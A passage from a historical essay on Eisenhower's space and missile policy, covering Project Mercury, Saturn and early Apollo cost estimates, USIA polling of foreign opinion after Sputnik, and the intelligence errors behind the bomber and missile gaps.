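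Putting a man into orbit was harder to present as useful. NSC 5814/1 admitted that unmanned vehicles could carry out the scientific work then in view, though it said human judgement would be needed one day. Its more immediate reason for sending people was that "to the layman" a person in orbit would represent the true conquest of space, and that no instrument could have the same psychological effect. It also suggested that Americans might have to visit other planets to reject a Soviet claim to own them.

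The air force already had a plan called Man in Space Soonest. In August 1958 Eisenhower gave the task to NASA instead, and in October Glennan approved what became Project Mercury. ARPA remained a minor partner, with two seats to NASA's six on the panel that supervised the work. Mercury would launch one man in a small capsule on an Atlas rocket, send him round the earth and bring him down in the sea. Shorter flights on a Redstone would come first. Eisenhower had NASA choose its astronauts from among military test pilots, which spared it a public competition, but the seven men became celebrities as soon as NASA introduced them in April 1959.

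That same month Mercury received the government's highest priority, Eisenhower's clearest concession to the race. NASA's engineers, the air force and much of Congress wanted an American in orbit, and he went along without much enthusiasm. The project had some appeal for him because it used missiles the country was already building, had a definite end and, at about $350 million, cost much less than anything that might follow it.

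In December 1960 Eisenhower's own science advisers told him that the chief justification for Mercury's timetable was the political wish to be the first nation with a man in orbit, "or at least to be a close second". They also worried about safety, because the Atlas could barely lift the capsule, which left little weight for anything to protect the astronaut. An Atlas carrying an empty capsule had exploded that July, and in November a Redstone had risen a few inches and settled back on its pad.

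### Saturn, and the search for one clear advantage

American warheads were light, so the Atlas did not need to be as powerful as the Soviet rocket, which could lift several times as much into orbit. In 1958 ARPA assigned Wernher von Braun's team to develop a much larger rocket, later called Saturn, whose first stage would use a cluster of eight engines to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust.

Saturn was nearly cancelled the following year, when Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, saw no military need for it and tried to cut off its funding. In October 1959 Eisenhower decided to transfer Saturn and von Braun's team to NASA. On 14 January 1960 he wrote to Glennan that it was essential to push ahead with high-thrust rockets, and told him to find out how much more money it would take to speed up the work. Saturn got top priority a few days later. Eisenhower then asked Congress to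 raise NASA's next budget from $802 million to $915 million, mostly for Saturn.

Eisenhower wanted the Saturn rocket more than he wanted Mercury. Thrust was the one field in which he accepted that the United States was behind. Saturn could carry people, take heavy instruments to Venus and Mars, or put several satellites into orbit together, so spending more on it did not commit him to any particular flight.

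The Council revised its space policy in the same weeks. A draft prepared for *December 29, 1959 Meeting of the National Aeronautics and Space Council* (1959) described the psychological impact of space as being of "broad significance to national prestige". The final version, dated 26 January 1960, included a plan for acting on this. According to excerpts from the National Security Council's *NSC 5918* (1959), officials were to pick "one or more projects" that promised a demonstrable advantage over the Soviets and stress them. The projects had to be worth doing anyway and could not crowd out solid achievements elsewhere. The Council had taken more than two years to accept Larson's view, and he had left the government by then.

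### What NASA cost

NASA's budget shows how far Eisenhower had moved. Dryden, now Glennan's deputy, gave the Council the figures in December 1960. The federal fiscal year then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1962 began in July 1961.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget, $ million | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 338.9 | – |
| 1960 | 523.6 | +54% |
| 1961 | 915.0 | +75% |
| 1962, Eisenhower's last request (January 1961) | 1,109.6 | +21% |
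| 1962, Kennedy's revised request (May 1961) | 1,784.3 | +95% |

Dryden's figure for 1962 was $1,159.2 million, slightly more than Eisenhower requested the next month. NASA's budget nearly tripled in two years under Eisenhower, although he said he was not racing. His last request would have slowed the growth sharply without cutting anything. Kennedy's revised request, made in two steps, was 61 per cent larger than Eisenhower's.

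Eisenhower disliked the trend. He reminded the Council that two years earlier people had spoken of $1 billion a year as the upper limit for space. Maurice Stans, his budget director, replied that the figures were about as low as they could go unless the government cancelled a big project such as Saturn. They resulted from decisions the government had made some time earlier. Eisenhower had approved each decision because it seemed reasonable, but together they had pushed spending above his ceiling.

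### The price of a landing

NASA's planners were meanwhile planning well beyond Mercury. In June 1959 a NASA committee chose a Moon landing as the long-term goal of human spaceflight, after George Low, a NASA engineer, had lobbied its members. In December the agency was more cautious in its first long-range plan, which included flights around the Moon and a space station. Eisenhower first learned in May 1960 that NASA was considering a landing, when it sent its budget proposals to his budget office. He asked George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian, to find out what the plans were for and what they would cost.

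Glennan also had doubts about Apollo, as NASA now called its next human spaceflight programme. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the Moon spacecraft, recounts that in November 1960 he estimated its cost at about $15 billion. Before NASA spent the money, he wanted a clearer explanation of the reasons for going, "international prestige or whatever they might be". He was willing to hear that the reason was competition with the Soviet Union, but he thought nobody had yet said so plainly enough for the government to decide whether it was worth the money.

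Kistiakowsky gave the question to six men under Donald Hornig, a chemist at Brown University. They finished on 16 December 1960. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) put a price on each stage:

| Goal | Likely date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A man in orbit (Mercury) | – | About $350 million |
| A flight around the Moon and back | About 1970 | About $8 billion |
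| A landing on the Moon | About 1975 | A further $26–38 billion |

The first two figures rested on hardware that already existed or that NASA had designed in some detail, but the third was much less reliable. No planned rocket could land people on the Moon with enough fuel to bring them back, so the panel assumed that NASA would have to build a giant rocket called Nova. Based on past experience, they assumed that the cost of such a programme was roughly proportional to the rocket's empty weight. Nova would weigh about six times as much as Saturn, so they multiplied Saturn's yearly costs by six. NASA argued that it could reuse some of the engineering, so they also tried a factor of four. They shifted these costs seven years later, because Nova was about seven years behind Saturn, and added up the costs of both rockets to 1975. The total was between $33.5 billion and $46 billion in 1961 dollars.

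The panel knew that this estimate was rough. It also considered a method that sounded cheaper, in which several Saturn rockets would carry up parts of a spacecraft to be joined in orbit, but doubted that this would change the total much. Glennan's figure of $15 billion was less than half the panel's lowest estimate, so the Council was about to discuss the project without a reliable estimate of its cost.

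The panel was more confident about the scientific case. Robots had to go first anyway, to test whether people could survive. They could go years earlier and could be less reliable, because nobody would die if one failed. Scientists could use what they learned from a first attempt to change the instruments and try again. Human senses were useful, but engineers could already imitate them remotely and leave the thinking to people on the ground. The panel concluded that "man-in-space cannot be justified on purely scientific grounds", though it allowed that further thought might reveal exceptions. It also conceded that much of the drive to explore space came from the dream of going there in person.

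The panel pointed out that a Moon landing was "implicit" in flying people on Saturn, because nothing else in the human programme would count as a really big achievement. This should have worried Eisenhower more than the cost did. NASA could justify Saturn for robots alone, but once the agency began using it to launch astronauts, the pressure to land them on the Moon would be hard to resist.

### The meeting of 20 December 1960

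The Council took up the subject four days later, with a month of Eisenhower's presidency left. Glennan spoke first and presented a chart of NASA's plans for the decade, which ended with a man on the Moon some time after 1970. According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 470th NSC Meeting* (1960), he stressed that the plan contained dates at which a president could stop it. In 1963, someone would have to decide whether to build Nova. Glennan himself had already decided not to begin a full human programme beyond Mercury.

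Eisenhower said he had a thousand questions. He understood the scientists' curiosity but not why they were in such a hurry, and he wondered why a particular flight had to take place in 1963 rather than 1965. He did not care whether a man landed on the Moon "soft or hard". He lacked a way to tell a valuable space project from a worthless one, and he feared that without one the country would develop a "Sputnik complex" and try to do everything immediately. Dryden objected that stretching the programme out would not make it cheaper. Eisenhower agreed, but said it would cost less in any one year.

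Then Kistiakowsky presented the Hornig panel's estimates, after warning that they would be unpleasant, particularly for Stans. He said that only political prestige or an urge to explore like Columbus's could justify sending people to the Moon. Eisenhower replied that, like Queen Isabella, "we were hocking our jewels" for it. When a Treasury official asked what it would cost to land a man and leave him there, Kistiakowsky told him $8 billion to $9 billion.

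In a short discussion of prestige, Kistiakowsky said he thought the space programme owed a great deal to the Cold War, because Soviet propaganda had persuaded people to judge a country's science by its rockets. He suggested that perhaps the government should teach people at home and abroad that there were other measures, after which it could slow the programme without political harm. Eisenhower said he could make better use of $1 billion elsewhere in the Cold War, and that another $500 million for American information services might do more good than the same sum spent on space.

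This was a better argument than the one it replaced, his 1957 objection that the country could not win every race. He had just told the Council that he would readily pay for programmes that were "necessary for psychological reasons", and he was now asking what else the same money might buy in the contest for opinion. Nobody in the room could tell him. The acting head of the Information Agency was present, but the minutes do not record him saying anything. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, offered the only evidence, saying that American presentations on space had greatly encouraged allies worried by Soviet propaganda. Those presentations described the programme the country already had, so they did not support the case for a landing.

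Alan Waterman of the National Science Foundation agreed with Kistiakowsky that instruments should do the work wherever they could. He also suggested that the competition would disappear if countries explored space together. Gordon Gray, the national security assistant, said he had not realised the scientists had such a low opinion of sending people into space. Eisenhower said he was ready to state that he saw "no scientific or psychological reason" to go beyond Mercury, and he called a man on the Moon "sheer Buck Rogers fiction", after the comic-strip spaceman. Glennan said his hardest job was keeping the programme sensible. He wrongly expected the urge to send people into space to fade as robots produced solid results.

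The Council's formal decision was milder than the president's language, recording only that "further testing and experimentation" would be needed to show whether there were valid scientific reasons for human flight after Mercury. Eisenhower used almost the same sentence in his last budget message, on 16 January 1961. This wording did not forbid a Moon landing, but it mentioned only scientific reasons, which his advisers had just told him did not exist, and left out the political reason that everyone at the meeting had been discussing. Saturn stayed in the budget, and Eisenhower's successor inherited the rocket, the agency and a plan leading to the Moon, and was free to ignore the advice.

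Kennedy's scientists at first sounded much like Eisenhower's. In a report that NASA reproduces, a panel that reviewed the programme for the incoming administration preferred the most ambitious projects to be the work "of all mankind" rather than of competing nations. Kennedy reversed course in May 1961, six weeks after the first Soviet manned flight, and committed the country to a moon landing by the end of the decade.

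### Out of office

Eisenhower kept his criticism mostly private at first. In August 1962 he asked in the *Saturday Evening Post* why the country was in such a hurry to reach the Moon and the planets. He wrote that the United States already led the world in scientific exploration, except in the power of its rockets. He wanted it to proceed in an orderly way, with each step building on the last, rather than make "a mad effort to win a stunt race".

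He was ruder the following June, telling Republican congressmen at a breakfast in Washington that anybody who would spend $40 billion "in a race to the moon for national prestige is nuts". The figure was in the middle of the Hornig panel's range and about twice NASA's estimate at the time. NASA landed two men on the Moon in July 1969, six years before the panel had thought likely, without building Nova. In 1973 it told Congress that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion.

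## Foreign opinion: was there real prestige to lose?

Eisenhower believed that firsts in space would impress foreigners for a while but do little for American security. Throughout his second term, the US Information Agency (USIA), which explained the United States abroad, gathered evidence of foreign opinion from newspapers and its own polls. He was about half right. Sputnik raised the Soviet Union's standing for longer than he seems to have expected, but it is hard to name a government that changed sides because of it.

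### The first reports, 1957

Soviet standing in Western Europe was poor before Sputnik. After the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary in late 1956, a USIA "barometer" of West European opinion, now online at the National Security Archive, reported that Soviet prestige had fallen to new lows. Only about one person in ten saw any justification for the use of force.

On 17 October 1957, thirteen days after the launch of Sputnik, USIA finished an informal study of world reaction to it. According to Portree's summary, the study concluded that people widely accepted Soviet claims to lead in science and technology, that allied countries feared the military balance was shifting, that Soviet propaganda in general had become much easier to believe, and that American prestige had suffered a severe blow. A copy survives in the files of Eisenhower's national security assistant, so the findings reached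 the White House.

The analysts added that the near-hysteria in the United States had made friendly countries more worried. Few people in Paris or Karachi could judge a rocket, but they could see that Americans were frightened. To that extent Eisenhower's calm was good foreign policy, and the senators who warned of disaster were adding to the loss of prestige they complained about. But foreigners also had other reasons to worry, and his reassurances were probably less convincing after a Vanguard blew up in front of television cameras.

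Late in the year George Allen, who had succeeded Arthur Larson as USIA's director, sent guidance to his overseas posts in the *Circular Airgram From the United States Information Agency*. He acknowledged that Soviet prestige had risen and that confidence in American leadership had fallen. He warned that Moscow was using its gains to push for two-power talks, hoping to split the United States from its allies. He told his staff to publicise the many peaceful fields of science in which the free world led, and never to sound belligerent. He had also noticed that in many places people's main question was no longer who was ahead in the arms race but whether there would be a war, which an American space spectacular could not have answered.

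### Neck and neck by 1959

USIA's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (7 July 1959) reviewed opinion region by region, almost two years after Sputnik. It found that interest had fallen, that reporters covered later flights less often and more soberly, and that audiences had learned to look for the propaganda in a launch.

The analysts described one lasting effect of Sputnik as "a revolutionary revision of estimates of Soviet power and standing". Before 1957 people almost everywhere had assumed that the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in science and industry, and Sputnik persuaded them that it could compete. American flights had since restored confidence in American science, but not the belief that the Soviet Union was far behind.

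| Place | Who people thought was ahead, July 1959 |
|---|---|
| Western Europe | United States in science and technology generally, Soviet Union in space |
| Latin America | About equal in space |
| Japan | Increasingly, about equal: Americans ahead in quality, Soviets in quantity |
| Africa | Probably about equal in space |
| India | Soviet Union, as the world's scientific leader |
| Greece | United States in science generally, Soviet Union probably in space |
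| Turkey | United States in science generally, with divided views on space |

Most people expected the lead to change hands repeatedly and no longer treated any single flight as decisive. The analysts thought that only "the most massive or spectacular successes" would now shift opinion much. If they were right, a government that chased every first would have gained very little from most of them, as Eisenhower supposed. Their judgement was also compatible with Larson's advice to pick one or two very large goals and win those.

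Eisenhower's restraint lost the United States some prestige, including among the allies whose confidence it most needed. Western Europeans widely blamed the Soviet lead on his administration's refusal to mount a crash programme, and they minded all the more because they relied on American arms for their own safety. People in every region tended to treat success in space as a sign of military power, a confusion Eisenhower had tried to clear up at his October 1957 press conference.

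The evidence in the assessment is uneven. The analysts relied heavily on newspapers and the views of educated people, and they admitted that they had too little evidence for parts of the Near East and South Asia. Their evidence from Turkey conflicted. Turkish commentators wrote that the United States had been caught off guard but had now overtaken the Russians, while most students in a survey at Ankara University thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space. The analysts suspected that people who depended on American protection were reassuring themselves. Newspapers in allied countries may therefore have expressed less doubt than their readers felt.

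### The survey that Nixon would not release

In 1960 Allen told a congressional committee, according to Time's *Face the Race*, that most of the world now believed the Soviet Union was ahead in science and technology. This was awkward for the administration, which maintained that there was no race. On 17 March an intelligence official circulated a short memorandum, the CIA's *Indications of Shifting Free World View of Power Balance* (1960). Its quick survey suggested that foreigners might be gradually giving up the idea that the United States was by far the strongest power. The official called this evidence "by no means conclusive" but thought that such a shift might have "enormous though intangible effects" on the Cold War.

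That summer USIA surveyed opinion on military strength in nine or ten countries. Kennedy, by then the Democratic candidate for president, later named eight of them: Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Indonesia and Pakistan. The *New York Times* reported an almost unanimous belief that the Soviet Union was the leading military power, and an expectation that it would keep or widen its lead over the next ten years. According to the paper's headline, the near-unanimity was "among the nations sampled", so it probably refers to agreement among countries rather than among nearly all the people polled.

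This verdict was about armed strength, while the neck-and-neck verdict of 1959 was about space, so the two don't by themselves show a steep fall. Space was also at most one of several causes of the damage. Between the two verdicts, the Soviet Union had shot down the U-2, the Paris summit had collapsed, and riots in Tokyo had led to the cancellation of Eisenhower's visit to Japan. Kennedy himself blamed these events.

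The administration kept the survey secret and would not show it even to William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Meanwhile Vice President Nixon, the Republican candidate, was telling voters that American prestige was at an all-time high. Kennedy challenged him to get the polls released.

Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later described how the USIA polls got out, in a passage that Ford (1966), then the House Republican leader, quoted to journalists in *The Poll That Never Was*. In October 1960 another aide, Mike Feldman, obtained copies from a source outside USIA. Kennedy did not want to be accused of improperly acquiring classified papers, so he gave them to the *New York Times*, which printed them without saying how it got them. Kennedy could then quote the newspaper. An Eisenhower aide asked Allen to announce that his polls showed American prestige at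 a record high, but Allen refused.

On 25 October Kennedy (1960), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, Barrington School, Barrington, IL*, read out that morning's front-page story, which credited "reliable sources abroad" and so may have had a different origin from Feldman's copies. He asked how many countries would stay with the United States once they believed the communists were stronger. In another Illinois speech the same day, Kennedy (1960), in *Excerpts of Remarks by Senator John F. Kennedy*, went through Nixon's statements about the survey. Nixon had said that it was many months old and dealt with the period just after Sputnik, but USIA had carried it out that summer. Kennedy kept demanding the full text. The White House balked again, according to *Candidate Asks Show Of Report*, a newspaper report in the Bentley Historical Library.

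Nixon's claim was wrong by his own government's measurements, but Kennedy treated a poll about military strength as a measure of the country's overall standing. Time's *Who's Got the Button* (1963) called the issue "phony" for this reason. It added that many foreigners had understandably told pollsters that Russia was stronger, since Democrats were "yelling about the 'missile gap'". USIA had noticed something similar in October 1957, when American alarm increased alarm abroad.

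Kennedy released the old polls on the day of his first State of the Union address. Soon afterwards, officials were trying to undo the impression of American weakness that the campaign had helped to spread. In a memorandum printed by the State Department's Office of the Historian, they pointed out that many opinion leaders abroad believed the United States was behind. They wrote that nobody should imply in public that the country was weaker than the Soviet Union, whatever a current defence review found.

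Then the new administration began to keep its own polls secret. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and that October USIA reported who people in four allied countries thought was leading there. In percentages:

| Country | Soviet Union ahead | United States ahead | Neither of these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78 | 7 | 15 |
| France | 80 | 2 | 18 |
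| Italy | 62 | 11 | 27 |
| West Germany | 67 | 12 | 21 |

USIA sent this report only to the White House and two other agencies because it feared political trouble. According to Ford, the agency agreed with Congress in February 1963 to publish such polls after two years. That agreement later kept the agency from publishing polls that showed American prestige soaring after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so somebody leaked them to the *New York Times*.

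### Did anybody change sides?

The US intelligence agencies saw effects on governments as well as on opinion polls. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the Office of the Historian, they jointly wrote that after the Soviet successes and the first American satellite failures, other countries questioned American policies more closely and challenged them more often. Some doubted that they should rely so heavily on American protection. This was a real loss, because a doubtful ally may ask for more troops, more consultation or weapons of its own. But Sputnik worsened a problem that already existed. The agencies noted that the Western alliance had been under great strain since the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington had opposed a British and French attack on Egypt.

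Kennedy claimed much more in his October speeches, saying it was no coincidence that communists had gained their first footholds in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa while American prestige was declining there. The United States could no longer get a majority of United Nations members to oppose the admission of communist China. It had failed to persuade a conference of American states to condemn Fidel Castro by name, and the Baghdad Pact, a pro-Western alliance in the Middle East, had lost its only Arab member.

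Each of these setbacks has a more obvious explanation than satellites. Iraq left the Baghdad Pact after its army overthrew the king in 1958. Castro came to power by overthrowing a Cuban dictator whom Washington had armed. The United Nations was filling up with newly independent African and Asian states that did not want to take orders from either side. Kennedy was talking about prestige in general, and he may have been right that it mattered, but nothing in his list connects a lost vote to falling behind in space.

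No country left NATO between 1957 and 1960. Italy and Turkey agreed in 1959 to host American nuclear missiles, which suggests that neither was moving towards neutrality. India, where USIA thought Soviet flights had made the most decisive impression, was non-aligned before Sputnik and remained so. Kennedy's advisers later worried that falling confidence might turn West Germany or Italy neutral. Neither country left the alliance, although most people polled there in 1961 thought the Soviet Union was winning in space. But Kennedy had announced the Moon programme by then, and its defenders could argue that the programme had reassured both countries.

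Kennedy assumed that countries join whoever looks stronger. He quoted a Singapore merchant who had told the Associated Press, "We intend to be on the winning side." A country that fears a stronger Soviet Union may instead cling more tightly to the United States, and in 1959 USIA found signs of both reactions. Uneasiness had grown in Southeast Asia, where people feared being dragged into a war between the great powers, and there was some neutralist feeling among allies with American bases. But newspapers in countries that depended on American arms welcomed American launches extravagantly. The analysts could not tell which reaction was stronger.

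### Is prestige a form of power?

Political scientists disagree about why a strong country should care what others think of its rockets. Some draw on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described society as a set of "fields", each with its own kind of capital. In a university, for example, publications and citations give a person rank. Capital becomes *symbolic* when people accept it as a sign of standing or authority.

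Military and economic strength usually determine which states lead. Occasionally, for historical reasons, another contest comes to matter far more than its practical value would suggest, as the competition for colonies did in the nineteenth century and the competition in space did almost overnight in October 1957. On this view, a leading power whose right to lead is in doubt may sensibly spend a fortune on such a contest, even with no military or economic return, because its followers are judging it by the contest. It will stop spending once the doubt passes.

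The Chinese treasure fleets of the fifteenth century are an older example. The Yongle emperor, who had seized the throne from his nephew, sent fleets around the Indian Ocean from 1405 to persuade foreign rulers to acknowledge him as their superior. The first fleet carried about 26,000 soldiers and officers. The fleets brought home ambassadors, a few kings and some giraffes, but did nothing about the northern nomads, who were the real threat to the dynasty. The voyages ended within ten years of his death, under successors who had inherited the throne. His motive is partly a guess, because the court's own records of the voyages have not survived.

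The American evidence is better. In May 1961 the head of NASA, James Webb, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy to pay for projects aimed mainly at prestige, even where ordinary standards could not justify the cost. Kennedy told Webb in a taped meeting in November 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Russians justified such spending. Webb wanted a broader aim. Kennedy answered that the new particle accelerator at Stanford was costing $125 million and that everybody told him it made the country first in the world in its field, but that nobody knew anything about it.

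This was a good reply to George Kistiakowsky, who had suggested to Eisenhower in December 1960 that the government teach people to judge science by something other than rockets. A leading power cannot easily choose how others judge it. USIA had been drawing attention to the rest of American science since 1957, but in 1959 its analysts still found that people saw each new launch as part of a race with the Soviet Union.

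Joslyn Barnhart, a political scientist who has studied the European scramble for African colonies, puts more weight on humiliation. She argues that states assert their status after an insult or a public defeat, often to the detriment of their material interests. The timing of the Moon decision fits her argument, since Kennedy announced it within weeks of Gagarin's flight and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. But a project can relieve a government's embarrassment without impressing anyone abroad.

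Other scholars stress the expense of space programmes. Only a rich and well-organised country can run a large one, so success is hard to fake. Sputnik was therefore reliable evidence of the rocket's power, though many people took it to prove more than that.

Sceptics reply that allies stay for protection and trade, and that any prestige from a space flight soon fades or is lost with the next event. Soviet prestige in Western Europe rose from a new low after Hungary to a new high after Sputnik in about a year. American prestige recovered after the Cuban missile crisis, which had nothing to do with space exploration. Time pointed out that by 1963 Kennedy himself had said publicly that the United States should not base its policies on foreign opinion.

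The USIA reports favour the view of Bourdieu's followers that foreigners used space to judge a country's power, and the effect of the first Sputnik lasted too long for the sceptics to call it a passing mood. The polls about who was ahead in space are much less useful for determining whether those judgements gave any country power. A Frenchman could believe that the Soviet Union led in space and still want American troops in Germany. The polls also cannot show how opinion would have changed if the army had launched a satellite in 1956, or if Eisenhower had spent the same money on information services or foreign aid.

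In July 1969 USIA measured how a major American success in space affected foreign opinion, running surveys in Britain, France, India, Japan, the Philippines and Venezuela immediately before and after the first Moon landing. Americans had several years of successful flights behind them by then, so the landing had less lost ground to recover than a similar feat would have had ten years earlier, but it was also the most expensive space spectacular yet. According to USIA's *Report Prepared in Research Service, Office of Research and Assessment*, American standing in science and space rose considerably. Opinion of American military strength rose slightly in Britain, France and Japan and moderately in Manila. General opinion of the United States improved considerably in France but barely changed in three other allied countries, Britain, Japan and the Philippines.

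## The missile gap: how a false Soviet lead became an accusation

Foreigners who told pollsters in 1960 that the Soviet Union was the stronger military power were repeating what American senators and columnists had been saying for two years. The senators had grounds for the claim. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs ready on launchers by the middle of 1961, far more than the United States had planned for itself, but the Soviet Union had only four by then.

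### The bomber gap

The agencies had made a similar mistake before. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the missile gap to an earlier scare about bombers, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA. On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow flying display counted 28 Bison long-range bombers flying past in three groups. Air force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it showed. Its analysts then estimated the Moscow factory's floor space from captured German photographs and assumed that it ran two shifts. They applied a "learning curve", which American aircraft makers used to predict how output rises with practice, and added a second factory that nobody had seen. In 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' agreed forecast, predicted that within four or five years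 the Soviet Union would have up to 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

Economists at the CIA, led by Edward Proctor, checked the official estimate of Bison production against the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five. The air force had assumed batches of ten, so actual output was about half the official figure. The display had probably included every Bison the Soviet Union owned, unless, as some analysts later guessed, the same aircraft had flown past twice.

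The argument over bombers continued until the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik shifted both sides' attention to missiles. The agencies then cut the bomber forecast but kept the belief behind it, that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American bases and cities. American studies had estimated that this would take about 500 bombers. In Kaplan's account, which relies heavily on interviews, air force intelligence simply replaced the 500 bombers with 500 ICBMs.

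When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, Eisenhower asked General Goodpaster to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates and reported how many of their assumptions had proved wrong. The error about bombers gave the president good reason to distrust the new missile forecast, though it did not prove that forecast wrong.

### From six test flights to 500 missiles

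A radar in Turkey and other sensors tracked Soviet test flights, and in August 1957 a U-2 photographed the launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. From this evidence, analysts estimated the missile's size, range and payload. By August 1958 they had recorded four to six flights of about 3,500 nautical miles.

They next estimated that the first ten missiles would be ready for use in 1959. Then they estimated how fast the Soviet Union could add more. Nobody had seen missiles coming off a production line, so air force analysts again estimated floor space from photographs, applied the learning curve and assumed that other factories would start making missiles later.

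*Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the August 1958 estimate reproduced by the State Department, judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ten, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962. A footnote explained that both numbers were "selected arbitrarily" to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and were not forecasts of how many missiles Moscow would want. The estimate also acknowledged that analysts had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missile.

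People outside the intelligence agencies then compared these figures with American plans. In 1958 the United States intended to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961, so the Soviet lead might reach 500 to 65. But this compared the most that Soviet industry might manage, if its government gave the order, with the number Washington had chosen to buy. American factories could have built more than 65. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) notes that the agencies did not make this comparison, and argues that their estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. That is a little generous to the agencies, since they supplied the alarming Soviet figures.

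In 1959 the analysts changed their method. A panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it learned that there had been only 15 and concluded that the Soviet Union was proceeding at a deliberate pace, without a crash programme. The agencies therefore tried to judge what Soviet leaders intended to build, as well as what they could build. They also began to count missiles on launchers, because stored missiles could not be used in a surprise attack.

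To judge Soviet intentions, American intelligence agencies calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to attack American bomber bases. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* prints their conclusions, which they approved in February 1960. The Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging the bases. Even then it would have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air and from ships and submarines at sea. The agencies saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build such a force in time, so they forecast 140 to 200 missiles. The chief of air force intelligence dissented. He thought that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until it had it.

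The table gives the main forecasts. The 1957 and 1958 forecasts show how many missiles the Soviet Union could have, while the later ones show how many the forecasters expected it to have.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at the earliest | 500 at the latest | – | – |
| August 1958 | 100 (during 1960) | 500 (during 1961) | 500 at the latest | – |
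| February 1960, agreed range | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, air force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | – | – | – | 400 |
| August 1960, air force | 35 | About 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, army and navy | A few | About 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, air force | – | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | – | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 |
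| September 1961, air force | – | About 50 | About 100 | About 250 |
| **Actual Soviet launchers** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |
| American ICBMs planned in 1958 | 24 | 65 | – | – |
| American ICBMs in service | – | 57 (autumn) | – | – |

The agreed forecast of February 1960 for Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The same analysts were much more accurate about the shorter-range missiles that threatened Western Europe. They expected 250 launchers for these missiles in mid-1961, and in September 1961 they estimated that there were 250 to 300. They had much more evidence because the Soviet Union had been testing one type of these missiles about twice a month since 1955.

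American analysts overestimated the Soviet ICBM force mainly because they assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy in large numbers the missile it was testing. The R-7, the rocket that had launched Sputnik, weighed about 500,000 pounds. Its crews could not keep it fuelled for long, and it needed a railway and an enormous launching site. The CIA later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. They kept testing the R-7, however, and the Americans took each flight as a sign that deployment was coming. British analysts, who had much the same raw evidence but started from different assumptions, came closer to the truth.

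### Symington, Kennedy and Alsop

In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier told Senator Symington that somebody at the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests from its director, Allen Dulles. Lanphier, a wartime fighter pilot, had been Symington's assistant when Symington ran the air force. He now worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile and stood to sell more if the Soviet Union was ahead. On 6 August Symington took him to see Dulles, who said that the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. Dulles asked Colonel Earl McFarland, the air force officer in charge of a joint committee on missile intelligence, to look into the claim. McFarland found nothing to support it. His committee guessed that Lanphier's sources had also counted shorter-range missiles, which the radar in Turkey could detect too.

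Lanphier reasonably replied that Convair's engineers expected to test a missile at least twenty times before it was ready for service. If the Soviet Union had managed only six tests, it could hardly have 100 missiles ready in 1959 or 1960, so either the count of tests or the official forecast had to be wrong. Lanphier trusted the forecast and doubted the count, but the count was right. Over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly came to believe that the forecast was wrong, though they had too little evidence to produce a reliable new one.

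Symington complained to Eisenhower in person on 29 August. He brought a six-page, top-secret letter, which a State Department list of documents describes as concerning the "question of a missile gap". Eisenhower replied that Symington's informants in the air force could not know everything that senior intelligence officials knew. Eisenhower was thinking of the U-2 and the radar in Turkey, but he mentioned neither.

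By then Kennedy had given the accusation its name. On 14 August 1958, while running for re-election, he told the Senate that the country could afford "the steps necessary to close the missile gap". Robert McNamara, later his defense secretary, said Symington had given Kennedy the air force's figures.

Joseph Alsop, whose column ran in newspapers across the country, printed much larger figures. In October 1959 he wrote that classified intelligence projected as many as 1,500 Soviet ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. Four months later the air force officially forecast 800 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, including missiles without launchers, and no other agency's forecast was nearly as high.

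### Johnson asks about the yardstick

Lyndon Johnson's Senate subcommittee opened its hearings on satellites and missiles in November 1957. Its roughest session on the missile gap came on 29 January 1960, when it met jointly with the Senate's new space committee, which Johnson also chaired, to question Dulles in secret.

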